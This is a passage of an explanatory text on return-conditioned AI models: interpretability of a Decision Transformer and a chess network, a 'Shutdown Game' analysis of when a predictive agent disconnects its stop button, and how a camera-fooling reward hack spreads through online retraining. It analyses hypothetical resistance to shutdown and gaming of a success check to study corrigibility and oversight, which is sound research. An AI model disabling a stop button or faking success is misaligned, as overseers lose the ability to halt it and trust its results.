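Behavior alone doesn't show how a target return produces its effect. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom examined a one-layer network with two attention heads, which received only the current target return and a view of the surrounding grid. The agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the square earns a positive reward, and hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the episode.

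| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| −1 | Avoids | Doesn't avoid | Avoids |

Bloom then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. Without the first attention head, an agent with a target of −1 entered the green square when it approached from above. When it approached from the left, the layer after the attention heads kept it out instead. Without the second head, an agent with a target of 0.9 ran into obstacles.

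Roughly, the second head attends to the target return if the square ahead is empty, which makes the network more likely to move forward. If something is in the way, the head attends to the view of the grid instead, which makes moving forward less likely.

Some of the behavior came from the way the environment numbers its objects. It represents an obstacle as 6 and the green goal square as 8, and the network received these as plain quantities. The two inputs were therefore similar, and early versions of the agent avoided both objects. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the last step of each episode.

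In this network, the target mostly selects among simple rules, such as "if the target is high and an obstacle is ahead, turn". Bloom found no sign of a plan for reaching the green square, but a one-layer network that sees a single time step has little capacity for planning. He describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Larger networks can do more. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a 15-layer transformer that proposes moves with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the transformer without the search, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

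They replaced the network's internal data for one square with data from a slightly altered board. This had an unusually large effect for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's data in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move about as much as a drop from 50% to 13% would. In a tenth of the puzzles, deleting a single attention weight out of roughly 1.5 million had nearly as large an effect. That weight carried information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. A probe (a small model trained on the network's internal data) also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy.

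In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play. This look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

The network learned this by predicting how often Leela's search had visited each move, so a loss that only rewards accurate prediction can produce look-ahead inside a network. But the search that produced the training data also looks ahead, and the network's proposals guide that search. Leela's training is therefore closer to the mug controller's retraining loop than to that of a Decision Transformer trained once on old records. The result doesn't show that cloning careless operators would produce planning.

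Look-ahead inside a network also doesn't guarantee that its behavior follows the plan. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, even though the signs of look-ahead were still present. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

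In 97% of these puzzles, a separate output of the network that estimates the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues then altered the network's internal data to weaken its late preference for safe play, and it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong. This is good evidence that a learned preference had overridden the calculation. Scoring only the network's moves would not have revealed that calculation.

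### The stop button

Whether the goal is in the input or in the network matters for safety. If it is only in the input, an engineer can change it, and prediction training hasn't taught the network to resist the change. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* therefore proposes using predictors to build corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown. The proposal assumes that later fine-tuning doesn't make the model's probabilities less accurate.

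Douglas's *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* describes the Shutdown Game, in which a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets the reward to zero. The player can disconnect the button at any time. A reward maximizer would do so immediately, but a Decision Transformer predicts what successful players did, and few of them disconnected the button.

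Suppose one recorded player in 1,000 disconnected the button on the first move, nobody did so later, and half of all uninterrupted games reached a high score. Disconnecting raises the chance of a high score only from 49.5% to 50%, so conditioning on a high score leaves the probability of disconnecting at about 0.1%.

One commenter pointed out that the result changes if the supervisor can press the button at every step, and the reweighting formula gives the size of the change.

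| When the supervisor may press | Chance that a connected player is never stopped | Model disconnects the button |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance per game | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1% chance per step, 500 steps | 0.7% | 13% |
| 1% chance per step, 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 96% |

In the last case, most of the very few players with high scores had disconnected the button, so an accurate predictor disconnects it too. As the commenter put it, such models will rarely deal with rare threats but can learn to deal with rare bottlenecks. Douglas had already acknowledged that the argument depends entirely on the training data.

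The commenter worried mainly about requesting a score higher than any in the data. A model that had learned how the game works might infer that only a player without a working stop button could get such a score. The model could then become likely to disconnect the button, even if recorded players almost never did. Douglas replied that an action with a very low prior probability may remain unlikely even if the model represents its benefits.

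Both effects are in the formula, and which one is larger depends on how much the button limits the score. If the supervisor presses it in only 1% of games, even an exceptional score remains possible with the button connected, so requesting that score does little to favor disconnecting it. If the score requires more playing time than the supervisor ever allows, disconnecting the button may be the only way to reach it. We can't settle the question from the formula alone, because training doesn't determine how a network responds to unseen targets.

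Another commenter asked where the records come from. A reinforcement learning agent would already have learned to disconnect the button, and a model trained on its games would copy that. The concern is realistic because the Atari data for the original Decision Transformer came from a Q-learning agent. The commenter added that a model starting from random play would need several rounds of conditioning to become competent, and each round would slightly favor players who had disconnected the button.

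With the 1% chance per game, each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by only 1/0.99, so raising the probability of disconnecting from 0.1% to 50% would take almost 700 rounds. With a 1% chance per step over 500 steps, two rounds raise it to 96%.

### How long human-like behavior lasts

Online generative modeling is meant to keep the safety benefits of imitation while improving on human performance. An engineer trains a model on human demonstrations, conditions it on a high return, and adds the model's own attempts to the training data. The Online Decision Transformer works this way. Advocates argue that the model starts out competent, so it doesn't need to explore dangerously, and that it also picks up norms the reward leaves out. For example, if no demonstrator knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to either.

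Repeated training on successes can erode this protection, as an earlier example shows. Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts the arm presses a mug against the camera lens, which always registers as a success. Assume for simplicity that other attempts keep succeeding 20% of the time. Each round then multiplies the odds of the camera trick by 5:

| Round | Share of attempts that use the camera trick |
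|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 6 | 61% |

Advocates expect new behavior to spread gradually like this, which gives people time to step in. They also suggest keeping a fixed share of human demonstrations, such as half, in the training data. In this example, keeping half would slow the trick's initial growth to a factor of about 2.5 per round, but the trick would still end up in about 75% of attempts. Keeping it rare would require more than 80% human demonstrations, which would also slow the arm's improvement at its real task.

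Human feedback can work better because it targets the trick directly. If reviewers catch 90% of the camera tricks and mark them as failures, the trick's success rate falls to 10%, and each round halves its odds. If they catch only half, it keeps spreading. The proposal included suggested experiments but no results, so how gradually bad behavior spreads in practice is still unknown. Even gradual spread is hard to spot early. After one round, the trick appears in 0.05% of attempts, and a reviewer who watches 500 of them has only a 22% chance of seeing it.
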